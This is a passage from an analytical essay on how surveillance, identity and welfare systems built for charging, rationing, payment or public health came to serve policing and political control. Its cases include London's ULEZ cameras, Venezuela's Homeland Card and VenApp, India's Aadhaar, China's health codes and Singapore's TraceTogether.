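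There is also pressure to use the cameras for policing. Turrell, a Conservative Assembly member, argues that if the city can use them to tax drivers, it should use them to cut crime, and points to the estimated 34,000 cars stolen in London each year. Once the cameras are up, not using them against crime can look negligent. In June 2026 another Assembly member, Keith Prince, raised the live feeds again. Khan agreed to look into the matter with TfL and the police, according to the AI-generated summary in Open Council Network's *London Assembly (Mayor's Question Time)* (2026).

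### Is the police use justified?

The police have a serious argument for using number-plate readings. Khan's decision states that the readings played a critical role in investigating every major terrorist incident of the previous seven years, and that detectives use them in every serious case where a suspect may have travelled by vehicle. In 2020 number-plate recognition supported 33,000 investigations. In a ten-week operation against violent offenders in 2021, officers used the data and other intelligence to arrest 332 people, 129 of them for violent offences, and recovered 47 stolen vehicles. The police estimate that matching this coverage with human surveillance would take thousands of officers working around the clock.

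These figures show that the data are useful, but not how much the charging cameras add. The Metropolitan Police concede that they cannot quantify the technology's part in the 33,000 investigations, and some of the readings came from their own cameras. The three-year gap is a better test. If losing three-quarters of the readings made little difference to how many serious crimes the police solved, the case for reconnecting would be much weaker.

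The force also limits who can search and audits a sample of searches, but it runs all of these controls itself. About 80 central staff can search the past twelve months of records, and about 220 others can search the past 90 days. An audit team reviews 5 percent of the searches of older records and 2 percent of the rest.

In 2021, 91 percent of respondents to a national survey and 84 percent of respondents to a London one backed police use of number-plate recognition. Fewer Londoners supported data sharing. The police's tables, based on 2,537 responses, show 73 percent in favour of the police using data from partners such as councils and TfL. A third of respondents had not known that the police had access to TfL's cameras. When TfL consulted on expanding the ULEZ in 2022, 63 percent said they were concerned about the use of their data and the extra cameras. The two results are compatible,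 because the consultation probably attracted many people who opposed the charge itself, and because people can want the police to catch burglars and still dislike being recorded on every trip.

The London sample behind the figures that Khan relied on was also lopsided. Men made up 64 percent of it and white people 81 percent, in a city where little more than half the population is white. Only 2 percent of respondents were Black and 4 percent Asian, although the police said in their own equality assessment that they expected readings from inner London to produce a disproportionate number of results for some demographic groups, because more Black and Asian people live there.

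Open Rights Group's *What's wrong with ULEZ* sets out the critics' main objections. The group complains that Khan widened access without a new public consultation. It also cites the government's Surveillance Camera Code, which TfL follows voluntarily. Under the code, nobody should use a camera system for a purpose that would not have justified installing it. The rule is demanding because officials would have to count the cost of the cameras even though the money has already been spent. Investigating terrorism might justify installing cameras in central London, but it is much less clear that investigating car theft would justify installing 4,400 of them.

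Another worry is that people may be less willing to attend a protest if they expect cameras to record their car. The police accept this, and accept that number-plate data can build up a picture of somebody's way of life, but they reply that the vast majority of protesters come by public transport. That limits the number of people affected, but those who drive may still be deterred.

The critics want to limit police access to the data, not abolish the charge. Open Rights Group suggests that an independent authority should approve police searches, as happens with phone records, or that a device inside the vehicle could work out the charge and report only the amount owed. TfL objects that it would still need a photograph to issue a penalty. But it would need one only for drivers who had not paid, so the police could no longer search everyone else's movements.

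### Moscow: the police came first

In the Moscow metro, police were using face recognition before passengers could pay with their faces, so the payment system did not make the policing possible. Police use face recognition there to detain protesters and men wanted for the army.

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, a messaging service, and detained him in the metro a week later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used face recognition to identify and then locate him. It held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

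The metro's own recognition system, Sfera, followed in 2020. It compares faces on camera with a list of wanted people and alerts officers to any match. Face Pay opened only in October 2021. To use it, passengers submit a photograph and link it to a bank card and a transport card, then look at a camera on the ticket gate to pass through.

Police went on to use face recognition against more people. On 12 June 2022, a national holiday, they detained 43 people in the metro, many of them activists or journalists. These detentions were largely meant to keep people away from protests that might not take place. After Russia began mobilising men for the war in Ukraine that September, police used the system to find men wanted for the draft, and they did so again from October 2025. This is function creep within a security system, as a tool for finding wanted criminals came to be used to deter protest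 and fill the army.

Face Pay may still have helped the police make these detentions. It gives a public body clear photographs of passengers who sign up, linked to their bank details. When it opened, the city promised to encrypt the data. Stanislav Shakirov, founder of the Russian digital-rights group Roskomsvoboda, warned that data held by the state-run metro could reach the security services. This is plausible, but nobody has publicly established that it happened, or that the cameras on the ticket gates supplied any of the matches behind the detentions. The two systems operate in the same stations, but that is not evidence that they share a database or equipment.

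The absence of proof carries less weight than usual here because the court in Glukhin's case found that Russian law did not require police to record their use of face recognition. A detainee therefore has little hope of discovering which photograph or camera led to the match. A better reason to doubt that Face Pay mattered much is that it holds only the faces of people who chose to enrol, and a man avoiding the draft is unlikely to be among them. Sfera scans everyone who walks past, and the state already has passport photographs to compare with those scans.

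Paying by face could also make the cameras seem more ordinary, just as Volokh describes an existing rule shifting attitudes. If so, the convenience came after the policing and made it easier to accept. Abolishing Face Pay would not have protected Glukhin, whereas London's police lost most of their readings as soon as the link to the charging cameras failed.

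## How do ration and welfare systems gain power over the people who depend on them?

When a family can get food only by showing a ration card, whoever can cancel the card has power over the family. A driver who dislikes London's charging cameras, by contrast, can take the train. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson stated the general rule that one party's power over another equals the second party's dependence on the first. That dependence grows with how badly the second party needs something and shrinks with the number of other places to get it.

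Some made-up numbers show how this works. Let L be what a family would lose if its card stopped working, q the chance, as the family sees it, that refusing an official's request will stop the card, and c the burden of doing what the official asks, such as attending a rally. The family complies when

q × L > c

Suppose a family would lose 5 units of well-being by attending a rally and 100 by losing its ration card. It will attend if it thinks staying home carries more than a 5 percent risk of losing the card. A family that could easily buy food elsewhere might lose only 10 without the card, so it would stay home unless it put the risk above 50 percent. If shops close or wages collapse, losing the card does more harm, so the threat gets stronger even though the card system hasn't changed.

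Because q is the family's own estimate, a rumour can have the same effect as a real policy. The threat is also easy to carry out. An arrest takes officers and a cell, but an official can stop a ration just by leaving a name off a list. If rations often arrive late, the family cannot prove why this one is missing, which keeps the political cost (P in the earlier cost rule) low.

### Britain's wartime card

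Dependence also keeps a register accurate. Britain's national register of 1915 went out of date because people had little reason to report a change of address. In *Identity cards in Britain* (2005), the historian Jon Agar writes that Sylvanus Vivian, the official behind the next register, concluded from this failure that a register needed "parasitic vitality". It had to depend on another system that people could not do without, and Vivian chose food rationing.

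Parliament passed the National Registration Act in September 1939. At the end of that month, enumerators visited every household and issued about 46 million identity cards. People needed the card to get a ration book, and food rationing began in January 1940. The government wanted the register for national service, security and rationing. Other offices soon found their own uses for the card. Post Office clerks asked for it before handing over parcels or savings, and police officers began demanding it from motorists they stopped.

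Britain's wartime identity-card register had 3 purposes in 1939, and by 1950, 39 government agencies had used it. These figures support the view that a register built for a few wartime jobs had become a general tool of administration five years after the war. Opponents of Britain's later identity-card scheme often said that the wartime card had gone from 3 uses to 39, but the first figure counts purposes and the second counts agencies. Several agencies can share a purpose, and one agency can have many, so the figures do not show a thirteenfold rise in uses.

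In December 1950 Police Constable Harold Muckle stopped Clarence Willcock, the manager of a dry-cleaning firm, for speeding in north London and asked for his identity card. The National Registration Act 1939 required Willcock to show it then or bring it to a police station within two days. Willcock, a Liberal, refused to do either. The magistrates convicted him for refusing but gave him an absolute discharge, which carries no punishment. He appealed, arguing that the emergency that had justified the Act was over.

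In 1951, seven judges upheld the conviction in *Willcock v Muckle* because the government had never formally ended the wartime emergency. But the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, criticised the police for routinely demanding identity cards. He said Parliament had passed the Act for security, and that using wartime laws this way in peacetime "tends to turn law-abiding subjects into lawbreakers". The police kept the power, but the judgment made it embarrassing to use. In February 1952, a new Conservative government abolished the requirement to hold a card.

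Food rationing had kept the identity card in use, but rationing could run without the card and did so until July 1954. This made the card much easier to abolish than it would have been in 1940. The National Health Service kept using the registration numbers for decades after the card was abolished. Britain is also a limited example of coercion through food, because the best-known dispute over the card was about police checks in the street rather than about officials withholding rations from their critics.

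### Venezuela's Homeland Card

In Venezuela, the benefit itself became the means of pressure. The Homeland Card is an identity card with a QR code, linked to the Patria System, an online platform that distributes social assistance. Venezuelans need the card to get CLAP boxes of subsidised food, according to the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA. CSIS's *The Maduro Diet* reports that the card also gave access to healthcare, university places and government jobs.

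The card was probably meant for control as well as convenience from the start. A Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2018) reports that Venezuela hired the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2017 to build the card's database, as part of a $70 million effort to bolster "national security". Anthony Daquin, a former government adviser who worked on an earlier version of the project, recalled that officials wanted "citizen control". ZTE's contract also covered a mobile payment system, so the same spending funded both convenience and control.

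Venezuelans grew more dependent on government food boxes as the economy shrank. By early 2018, the government counted six million families receiving them, and VOA described people in poor districts waiting anxiously for the monthly delivery while the country's own food production fell sharply. In Caracas Chronicles' *Freedom of Choice Starts at the Stomach* (2021), one recipient said she used to buy whatever she wanted at the supermarket but now had to take what the government sent.

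The government publishes little, so the best figures come from a university survey. UCAB's *Encuesta Nacional sobre Condiciones de Vida 2025* (2026) estimates that 7.63 million households, or 81.7 percent, received the boxes in 2025, down from 88.9 percent a year earlier. The boxes reached 87 percent of households in extreme poverty, but also 63 percent of those that were not poor. Only a third of recipients got a box every month, and just over half waited two or three months between deliveries.

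These figures are evidence against the idea that only loyal supporters were fed. But the government could still have used food for political pressure, because a government can threaten only people who have something to lose. A household used to waiting three months for a box also cannot easily tell whether a late one is a punishment or the result of a shortage.

To stay eligible, users of the Patria System must keep their details up to date and answer surveys about their income and consumption. *Watch the Watchers* (Azpúrua and Puyosa, 2026) found that the system also collects the names of users' relatives, the other parties to their bank transfers, and the people to whom they lend a car. It can therefore map the connections of people who have never registered. The platform's web address belongs to the ruling party, the PSUV, rather than to a state agency, so the party did not need to request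 access to the data.

On election days, Venezuela's ruling party set up kiosks called "red points" near polling stations. People had to renew their cards there in the 2017 regional elections, according to the Wilson Center's *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections*. Staff scanned voters' cards or typed in their details, and the party then telephoned benefit recipients who had not turned up. People who voted could get a bonus afterwards, and those who stayed at home could lose benefits. President Nicolás Maduro openly announced a bonus for voting in April 2018, three weeks before a presidential election, according to the OAS's *Preliminary Report on the Venezuelan Migrant and Refugee Crisis in the Region*.

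The red points can record who voted, but not whom they voted for. In 2018 a rumour spread that the QR code revealed a person's choice. Azpúrua and Puyosa say this is technically impossible, but some people believed the rumour and felt more pressure to vote for the ruling party. The rumour raised q in the inequality above at no cost to the government.

The influence of politics on who gets food is hard to measure because parties choose whom to reward at the same time as voters choose whom to support. *How Clientelism Works* (2023) addresses this problem by studying the state of Barinas, which unexpectedly had to repeat its election for governor in January 2022. The repeat election gave the government a reason to court voters there and nowhere else. Voters in Barinas became more likely to receive food packages than a control group. This is good evidence that elections affected the supply, but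 it covers food given as an inducement and provides little evidence of how often officials took food away.

The evidence on removal from benefits is mostly individual cases and what recipients believe. A man in a poor part of Caracas told Caracas Chronicles that getting the box "really is political". Marggie Orozco, a 65-year-old doctor, received a 30-year prison sentence for a WhatsApp recording in which she criticised the government and urged people to vote. Members of her community council had denounced her. They had threatened to exclude her from social benefits before the police came, but the threat did not silence her.

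The pressure also failed to win Maduro a majority in the 2024 election. Tally sheets collected by the opposition, which CNN judged legitimate, gave him about 30 percent of the vote, though nearly 89 percent of households received food boxes that year. If turnout was similar across households, no more than about a third of voters in recipient households backed him, even if all his votes came from those households. The card could be used to push people to vote, but their ballots were still secret.

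The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner anyway. American forces removed him on 3 January 2026, but in August the Patria System was still scheduling payments to heads of household, pensioners and public workers, as CiudadCCS's *Sistema Patria activa bonos del 3 al 8 de agosto* shows. Millions of people would lose income if his successor switched the system off.

### VenApp and the page for reporting protesters

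After the 2024 election the government turned to another system, a phone app called VenApp. Azpúrua and Puyosa trace an earlier version to the 2021 regional elections, when the ruling party used it to monitor whether its supporters were turning out. Most accounts begin with the app's public launch in 2022, as a messaging service with a helpline for power cuts and water failures. It caught on with the public only in 2023, after a relaunch that concentrated on failing services, so the convenience features brought many more users to what had begun as a party tool.

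On 30 July 2024, two days after the disputed vote, Maduro announced a new page in VenApp for reporting "fascist guarimbas", a hostile name for protests with street barricades. Users could also report "disinformation". Adrián González, who runs the Venezuelan fact-checking group Cazadores de Fake News, says in Global Voices' *VenApp, the Chavista app co-opted for harassment in Venezuela* (2024) that the extra module did not cost much to create. A Panamanian company had built the underlying platform to be adapted for different clients. A form for reporting the location of a broken water pipe needs few changes to report the location of a neighbour, so the adaptation cost, r, was close to zero.

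The danger was foreseeable. DFRLab's *How the Venezuelan regime weaponized video and messaging apps to persecute dissidents* notes that the lab had warned, in a report published that month, that VenApp could be used to report political activity and locate protesters. Amnesty International's *Venezuela* criticised the developers who added the function and the app stores that distributed the app for apparently not assessing this risk.

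Apple and Google removed the app on 31 July after a public campaign. This made it harder to recruit new users, but the app, including its reporting page, still worked for people who had already installed it. Supporters also shared the Android installation file on Telegram, and the government provided a browser version.

Maduro said on 2 August that he had received more than 5,000 reports, which he described as complaints about threats to party members and government supporters. The UN counted more than 2,400 detentions between 28 July and 8 August. Nobody has shown how many of these began with VenApp, and the security forces also used Telegram groups, social media and door-to-door raids. Derechos Digitales' *Elections open a new front of violence, repression, and censorship* (2024) doubts that the government could process all the reports it received, but argues that the mere possibility was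 enough to silence people. The QR code's effect also depended on what people feared.

VenApp returned to this role in October 2025, when Maduro feared an American attack and asked for a way for people to report "everything they hear, everything they read". Developers updated the app within a week. The new categories included drone sightings, "suspicious persons" and false information spread "for malicious purposes", and the reports went to the armed forces and militia units. In *Venezuela’s Maduro, fearing US attack, promotes app to report suspect behavior*, a Maduro supporter in a Caracas slum told Pozzebon that the app had worked beautifully for utility problems and that he would not hesitate to use it to inform on others if the country came under attack. An opposition supporter said she would never download it, so she also goes without the helpline.

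Since Maduro's removal, VenApp has moved back towards convenience. After earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026, the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, urged people to report missing relatives and damaged buildings through the app, according to Gestión's *Venezuela usa antigua app chavista como herramienta de búsqueda ante la emergencia* (2026). CiudadCCS's *VenApp activa plataforma para atender reportes de emergencia* (2026) announced that the reports fed into the state's emergency command. In July, Aray's *VenApp* (2026) explained how to report irregularities in aid distribution through the app. By October, people could also use it to submit health cases. In November, Aray's *Cómo pagar servicios desde la VenApp* (2026) described how to pay utility bills through it in three steps.

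These services are useful, and after an earthquake it makes sense to use whatever people already have on their phones. But they also get people back into the habit of using the app. Azpúrua and Puyosa found that the channel to the armed forces was still in place in March 2026. Even if a later government removes it, restoring it would be as easy as adding it was in 2024.

### India's Aadhaar and exclusion by error

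A household can also lose its food through error, when an eligible person fails a check because of a worn fingerprint, a dead internet connection or a missing number, rather than as punishment for what someone has said or done. The family goes hungry either way, but the remedies differ. A paper list that the shopkeeper can use when the scanner fails will fix many errors, though it will not help a critic of the government if the official who keeps the list is the one making the threat.

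The best measurements of exclusion by error come from India, where a 12-digit identity number called Aadhaar is linked to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. The government sells heavily subsidised grain through ration shops, and dealers have long diverted some of it to the open market. Officials hoped a fingerprint check at each sale would stop this.

The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested the idea in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, and published the results in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020). Of 132 sub-districts, home to about 15 million beneficiaries, they randomly assigned 87 to get the fingerprint machines early and 45 to get them late, as a control group. They then measured leakage, the gap between the grain that the government issued and the grain that households reported receiving.

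The fingerprint check by itself did not reduce leakage. A fingerprint proves that the customer came to the shop, but not how much grain the dealer handed over, so dealers who had been giving short measure could continue. Collecting rations became slightly more costly for the average household. Among the 23 percent of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand, the value of benefits fell by about 10 percent. Averaged across all households, the loss was little more than 2 percent, so an official who looked only at the average could easily miss it.

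Leakage did fall in 2017, when the state began to use the machines' records to work out how much grain each dealer should have left and sent that much less the next month. Many dealers had already sold that grain, and they passed part of the shortfall on to their customers. Households bore roughly a fifth to a third of the reduction in grain issued, and the rest came out of leakage. This second result is less secure than the first because it rests on comparing the months before and after the change. The state suspended the practice within months, after complaints.

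A cancelled ration card harmed a household more than a failed scan did. In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Jharkhand after her family lost its ration card because the card was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said she had starved, while officials blamed malaria. When the same economists traced a sample of the cards that the state cancelled between 2016 and 2018, they found that nearly nine in ten belonged to real households. In November 2024 the Indian government credited digitisation and Aadhaar checks with removing 58 million "fake" ration cards, but cancellation does not prove that a card was fake.

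In a four-to-one ruling in September 2018, India's Supreme Court let the government keep requiring Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax, but struck down compulsory links to bank accounts and mobile phones and stopped private companies from demanding the number under the Aadhaar Act. The majority treated exclusion from benefits as a fault for the government to correct rather than a reason to end the requirement. The limits therefore protected people mainly where they had alternatives, while the poorest, who had no alternative to the ration shop, still had to pass the Aadhaar check there.

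Parliament restored some private use of Aadhaar in 2019 by letting banks and phone companies use it with the customer's consent. The checks also benefited people who relied on food rations. By 2022 a migrant worker could collect grain in any state, because a shop far from home could confirm the worker's identity. The central government then told everyone listed on a ration card to verify their identity again, and repeatedly extended the deadline into 2025. In January 2025 new rules allowed private companies to apply to use Aadhaar checks for services that promote "ease of living". By early 2026 the identity authority had also released a phone app that lets people prove their identity to hotels and other businesses.

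## How did health checks at the door become checks on protest and crime?

China's health code was a coloured square on a phone that showed whether the phone's owner might be carrying Covid-19. It could keep a person out of stations, hospitals, their office and their own housing compound. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou used it against people who wanted their savings back.

The health code was an emergency measure with serious consequences from its first day, but it grew out of two systems installed for convenience. The political scientist Patricia Thornton shows in *Grid Meets Web* (2023) that Tencent started from the program that let staff into its Shenzhen headquarters, and Alibaba from DingTalk, a messaging app for employees. District officials in Hangzhou met software engineers on 4 February 2020. The engineers had a three-colour code the next day, and the city released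 it a week later. Tencent's version was able to reach more than 100 million users within days because it ran inside WeChat, which people already had on their phones.

### From sign-up to refusal

To enrol, a resident opened the code in WeChat or in Alibaba's payment app, Alipay, linked it to a national identity number and answered some questions. The software combined the answers with location data from public transport, phone masts and earlier scans at building entrances. Local government departments added their own data, such as where confirmed cases had clustered. A green code allowed free movement. A yellow code meant a week of isolation and a red code meant two weeks of quarantine, and both required several negative tests to return to green. At an entrance, people scanned the venue's code or showed their own, and those with the wrong colour could not go in. No law clearly required anyone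 to install the app, but people could not take a bus without it.

Two features made the code easy to use for other purposes. First, at least one version was linked to the police early on. A *New York Times* analysis that Thornton cites found that the Hangzhou code sent each user's location and an identifying number to a police server. Second, local governments could change the rules that set the colours. Officials in Suzhou had the engineers alter the software so that they could mark the city's 8 million migrant workers as "provisionally safe" and could later withdraw that status.

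The colour on a phone had no effect unless someone at the door acted on it, and China already had workers who could do this. Since 2004 its cities had been dividing neighbourhoods into "grids" of about 10,000 square metres, a little larger than a football pitch. Each grid had several staff, who collected information on residents, settled disputes and delivered services. By the end of 2016, 93 percent of communities reported having such a system. Within a day of the Wuhan lockdown, the National Health Commission ordered every local government to use its grids against the virus. Grid workers then visited households, followed up contacts and enforced the scanning.

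These workers had no legal power to seal off a building or enter a home. Thornton argues that the code helped make up for this by making their decisions look like the results of a national technical standard. There was no single standard. Cities ran incompatible codes, and some people had to carry six. Thornton also argues that the epidemic moved power down to local offices, although most observers think of Xi Jinping as a centraliser. If that is right, a city official could find a new use for the code without asking Beijing.

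### The red codes in Zhengzhou

On 18 April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province shut down their online services, supposedly for a system upgrade, and then refused withdrawals at the counter. Police were investigating a shareholder of the banks for financial crime. Depositors from all over China travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and protested outside the banking regulator in late May. More planned to come in June.

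Then the depositors' health codes turned red. Some who arrived by train scanned the code at the station exit and could not leave. Police removed depositors and sent them home, according to Phoebe Zhang's *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished*. A woman in the city told the Chinese news site Sixth Tone, in *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, that her code and those of four relatives registered in the same household turned red on 14 June.

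City investigators counted 1,317 depositors with red codes, only 446 of them in Zhengzhou. The other 871 had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that somebody had sent them, and their codes turned red wherever they were (Global Times, *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*, 2022). One depositor in the coastal city of Qingdao saw her Zhengzhou code go red on 11 June. A week later her Qingdao code also turned red, though she had not left home. The software was evidently checking scans against a list of people, since two-thirds of those affected had not been near Zhengzhou.

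China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* names the five people whom the city punished on 22 June.

| Person | Position | Part in the decision | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng Xianbin | Head of social governance in the city's epidemic command centre | Made it | Dismissal from party and government posts |
| Zhang Linlin | Feng's deputy, and head of the city's Communist Youth League | Made it | Serious party warning and demotion |
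| Zhao Yong | Official responsible for social stability | Carried it out | Demerit |
| Chen Chong | Official responsible for managing health codes | Carried it out | Serious demerit |
| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of a city data company | Carried it out | Demerit |

Feng was also the second most senior official on the party commission for political and legal affairs, which oversees the police and courts. London's police needed a mayor's signature to receive charging-camera data, but Feng, whose ordinary job was public order, already had authority over the people who managed Zhengzhou's health code. The adaptation cost, r, was little more than the effort of obtaining a list of names. The investigators did not explain how officials got the banks' customer details. A Shanghai lawyer told Sixth Tone that the penalties were only party discipline and left the question of legal liability open.

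The investigators also concluded that Feng and Zhang had acted "without authorization". That may be true, and it fits Thornton's account of local officials with new powers, but the finding comes from the city's own disciplinary body, and it didn't convince many depositors.

Publicity worked faster than the law. The health codes of the woman in Zhengzhou and her relatives turned green again on the day the story broke in the national media. Hu Xijin, a prominent nationalist commentator, warned that such misuse could damage the legitimacy of the whole epidemic campaign, a risk that mattered to party leaders.

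Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that on 8 July, nine depositors in different provinces said their codes had turned red again. About 400 people planned to gather in Zhengzhou that day. One woman rang the city's hotline and her code turned green within minutes. The city's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an upgrade the night before. A random fault is unlikely to single out depositors, but the upgrade might have reactivated the list from June, which would mean that there was no new order but the list had never been deleted.

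The protests continued despite the codes. In July several thousand depositors gathered outside the Zhengzhou branch of the central bank, where police and men in white shirts beat many of them. The penalties did not last for every official. Caixin's *Career Rehabilitation of Punished Chinese Officials Raises Eyebrows* (2024) reports that by 2024 Zhang Linlin was party secretary of Zhengzhou's culture and tourism bureau.

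### What became of the codes

China abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022. The cabinet had said in 2021 that nobody should use epidemic data for other purposes, and that health codes should be destroyed or "properly handled" afterwards. Two months after the policy ended, South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code* described the different ways local governments had responded. Guangdong became the first province to delete its code's data. Beijing, Shanghai and Guizhou merged their codes into general government apps, and Shanghai's data centre said openly that its code had uses beyond the pandemic. A law professor in Hong Kong told the newspaper that officials no longer had a legal basis for keeping the data, but that enforcement was very weak. One anonymous source close to a provincial capital's data system thought, plausibly, that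 the records would probably go into a police database.

In March 2023 the city of Wuxi deleted a billion COVID-19 records and shut down 40 apps, according to Sixth Tone's *Citing Privacy, Wuxi Deletes 1 Billion Pieces of COVID-19 Data*. The city invited an auditor and a notary to watch. Few places followed its example, according to *When Grid Meets Web*, the manuscript version of Thornton's article.

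Checks at the door can continue even after health data is deleted. In September 2022, months before Guangdong wiped its health data, the provincial police launched a "residence code" that links a person's identity number and address to a code people scan to enter libraries, museums and hospitals. Thornton points out that officials could use it to keep people they consider troublesome out of public places, though this is a capability of the system rather than a recorded use. Guangdong's residents gained less from the deletion than the announcement suggested, because the province had already enrolled them in another system with a similar scanner.

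Public opposition stopped one extension of the health codes. In September 2020 Suzhou added a "civilisation code" to its health app, which was meant to award residents points for things like volunteering and good behaviour in traffic, and to give high scorers priority in public services. The city ended the trial after three days of furious criticism online. The health code itself was much more popular. In a survey of nearly 6,000 people that year, more than 90 percent expressed high confidence in it and hoped to keep it after the pandemic. By early 2023 delegates to the national legislature were proposing that governments delete or anonymise the data. Yet Caixin's *Wave of Respiratory Infections Sparks Rumors of Covid Health Codes Return* (2023) found that Chengdu's code still worked on 6 December 2023, a year after it had lost its purpose.

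### Singapore's forgotten power

Singapore's TraceTogether, a phone app or small token, used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby, and a second system, SafeEntry, recorded which venues people had entered. From about mid-2020, several ministers promised that TraceTogether data would be used only to trace contacts of Covid-19 patients. The government also published the app's source code, and volunteers from around the world helped improve it.

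Only about a fifth of residents downloaded the app at first, according to *Countries vowed to restrict use of COVID-19 data* (Tarabay, 2021). In November 2020 the government said it would reopen further only if at least 70 percent of the population signed up. Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition, recalled in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that sign-ups rose from about half the population to 70 percent in roughly two weeks, reaching the target on 21 December.

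Two weeks later, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data. Desmond Tan, the minister of state for home affairs, replied that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code empowers them to obtain any data for a criminal investigation (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The app had not gained new functions, and the law had not changed. The police had this power before the app existed, and a minister's promise could not override it. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told parliament that he had forgotten about the Code when he gave his assurances, according to a speech published by the opposition Workers' Party (2021). The government admitted its error within the week in the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*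 (2021).

Ministers disclosed one use of the data, in a murder inquiry. Tan (2021) told parliament in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that the police had asked for data about a murder in May 2020 but learned nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, asked how a victim's family would react if the police had information available and chose not to look, South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* reports. Supporters of police access to London's cameras make a similar argument. The argument is strong in the abstract, but this case did little to support it, and the government had damaged its credibility without helping the inquiry.

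It then wrote the power into a new law, with limits. As Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information explained in *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), the police could use data from either system only for seven categories of serious offence:

- unlawful use or possession of firearms, explosives, corrosive substances or dangerous weapons
- terrorism
- killing, or causing life-threatening injury
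- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody by someone likely to cause imminent harm
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault, such as rape

These limits override every other written law, including the Code. An officer who misuses the data can go to prison for two years. Requests must come from an inspector or above, and the criminal investigation department has to approve them. The law therefore allowed much less use of the data than the Code did, but considerably more than was originally promised. Some members of parliament wanted to add other offences, including those against vulnerable people. Tan agreed that the data would help to solve such crimes, but refused. Each further category would have had the same justification as the first seven, so only a fixed list could prevent further expansion.

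The disclosure did not lead to mass withdrawal. By the start of February, more than 80 percent of the population had the app or a token. But that figure measures enrolment rather than use, and one Singaporean lawyer told Tarabay that many people were talking about switching the device on only when they had to. Such limited use might have weakened a considerable health benefit. The ministry credited TraceTogether and related tools with cutting the average time for tracing contacts from four days to less than a day and a half.

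The programme did end. The news site Mothership (2023) reported that by February 2023 the health ministry had deleted the identifiable data from its servers and people could return their tokens. The government kept registration details for another year in case it needed to restart quickly, then deleted those too and dismantled the systems. According to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the only personal contact-tracing data that remain are those the police obtained for the murder case, which they will keep indefinitely in case somebody challenges the conviction or sentence.

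### Venue check-ins in Australia and Germany

Western Australia repeated Singapore's mistake faster. Its SafeWA app, launched on 25 November 2020, recorded each visitor's name, phone number, venue and time of arrival. The government promised to keep the records for 28 days and use them only for contact tracing. From 5 December many venues had to collect these details, and visitors who refused risked a year in prison or a fine of up to A$50,000.

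A week later someone murdered Nick Martin, a former leader of a motorcycle gang, at a racetrack near Perth. The police obtained an order for the check-in data within two days, and on 23 December they received 1,639 check-ins from the track. Morris and Bunn (2023) note in *When Trust Fails Purpose* that Christopher Dawson, who was both the state's emergency coordinator and its police commissioner, issued the rule making check-ins compulsory. As in Zhengzhou, one person held both public-health and policing powers.

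By late May 2021 the police had applied for SafeWA data seven times and succeeded three times. Their applications were no longer limited to murder cases, and one concerned an assault that left the victim with a cut lip. ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times* reports that the health department revealed the requests in March, when auditors asked who had been using the data. The government then asked the police to stop, and they refused. According to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*, the commissioner argued that officers may lawfully obtain any information unless a law expressly forbids it. In June parliament passed such a law, which, unlike Singapore's, has no exception for serious crime.

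Germany already had that kind of law before the incident in Mainz, but the police got the data anyway. The Luca app replaced the paper lists on which restaurants had to record customers' details, so it saved staff work as well as serving a health purpose. It encrypted the records, and a health office could read them only if the venue also agreed. On 29 November 2021, a man suffered fatal head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz. *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022) reports that the local health office, at the request of the police, pretended there had been an infection at the restaurant. The app's operator released the details of 21 guests, and officers contacted them as possible witnesses.

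The law in force clearly allowed the data to be used only for contact tracing, as the state's data protection commissioner pointed out in LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022). The authorities conceded that they had acted unlawfully. Encryption could not protect the data when an office entitled to unlock it did so under a pretext. The safeguards were still worth having, though. In DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022), the operator said it often received requests from law enforcement and routinely refused them. As of January 2022, Mainz was the only known case in which police had obtained the data.

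### Changing a status and reading a record

Officials in Zhengzhou changed people's health codes, while police in the other three places read data the systems had already recorded. Changing a code is far more coercive, because a false red code confines someone who is not suspected of anything by barring them at every door that checks it, with no officer or judge involved. TraceTogether's log of nearby phones could not have confined anyone in this way. Reading a log can still lead to an arrest, but a detective has to find something in it first, and a court can examine the result.

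The more coercive use was also easier to detect. A depositor whose phone turned red knew immediately, compared notes with others and called a journalist, and the city punished those responsible within about two weeks. People cannot tell when a detective reads their records. The Singapore request concerned a murder in May 2020 and became public the following January, after a question in parliament. In Western Australia, an audit revealed the police access. The advantage of easier detection depended on journalists being able to report the red codes.

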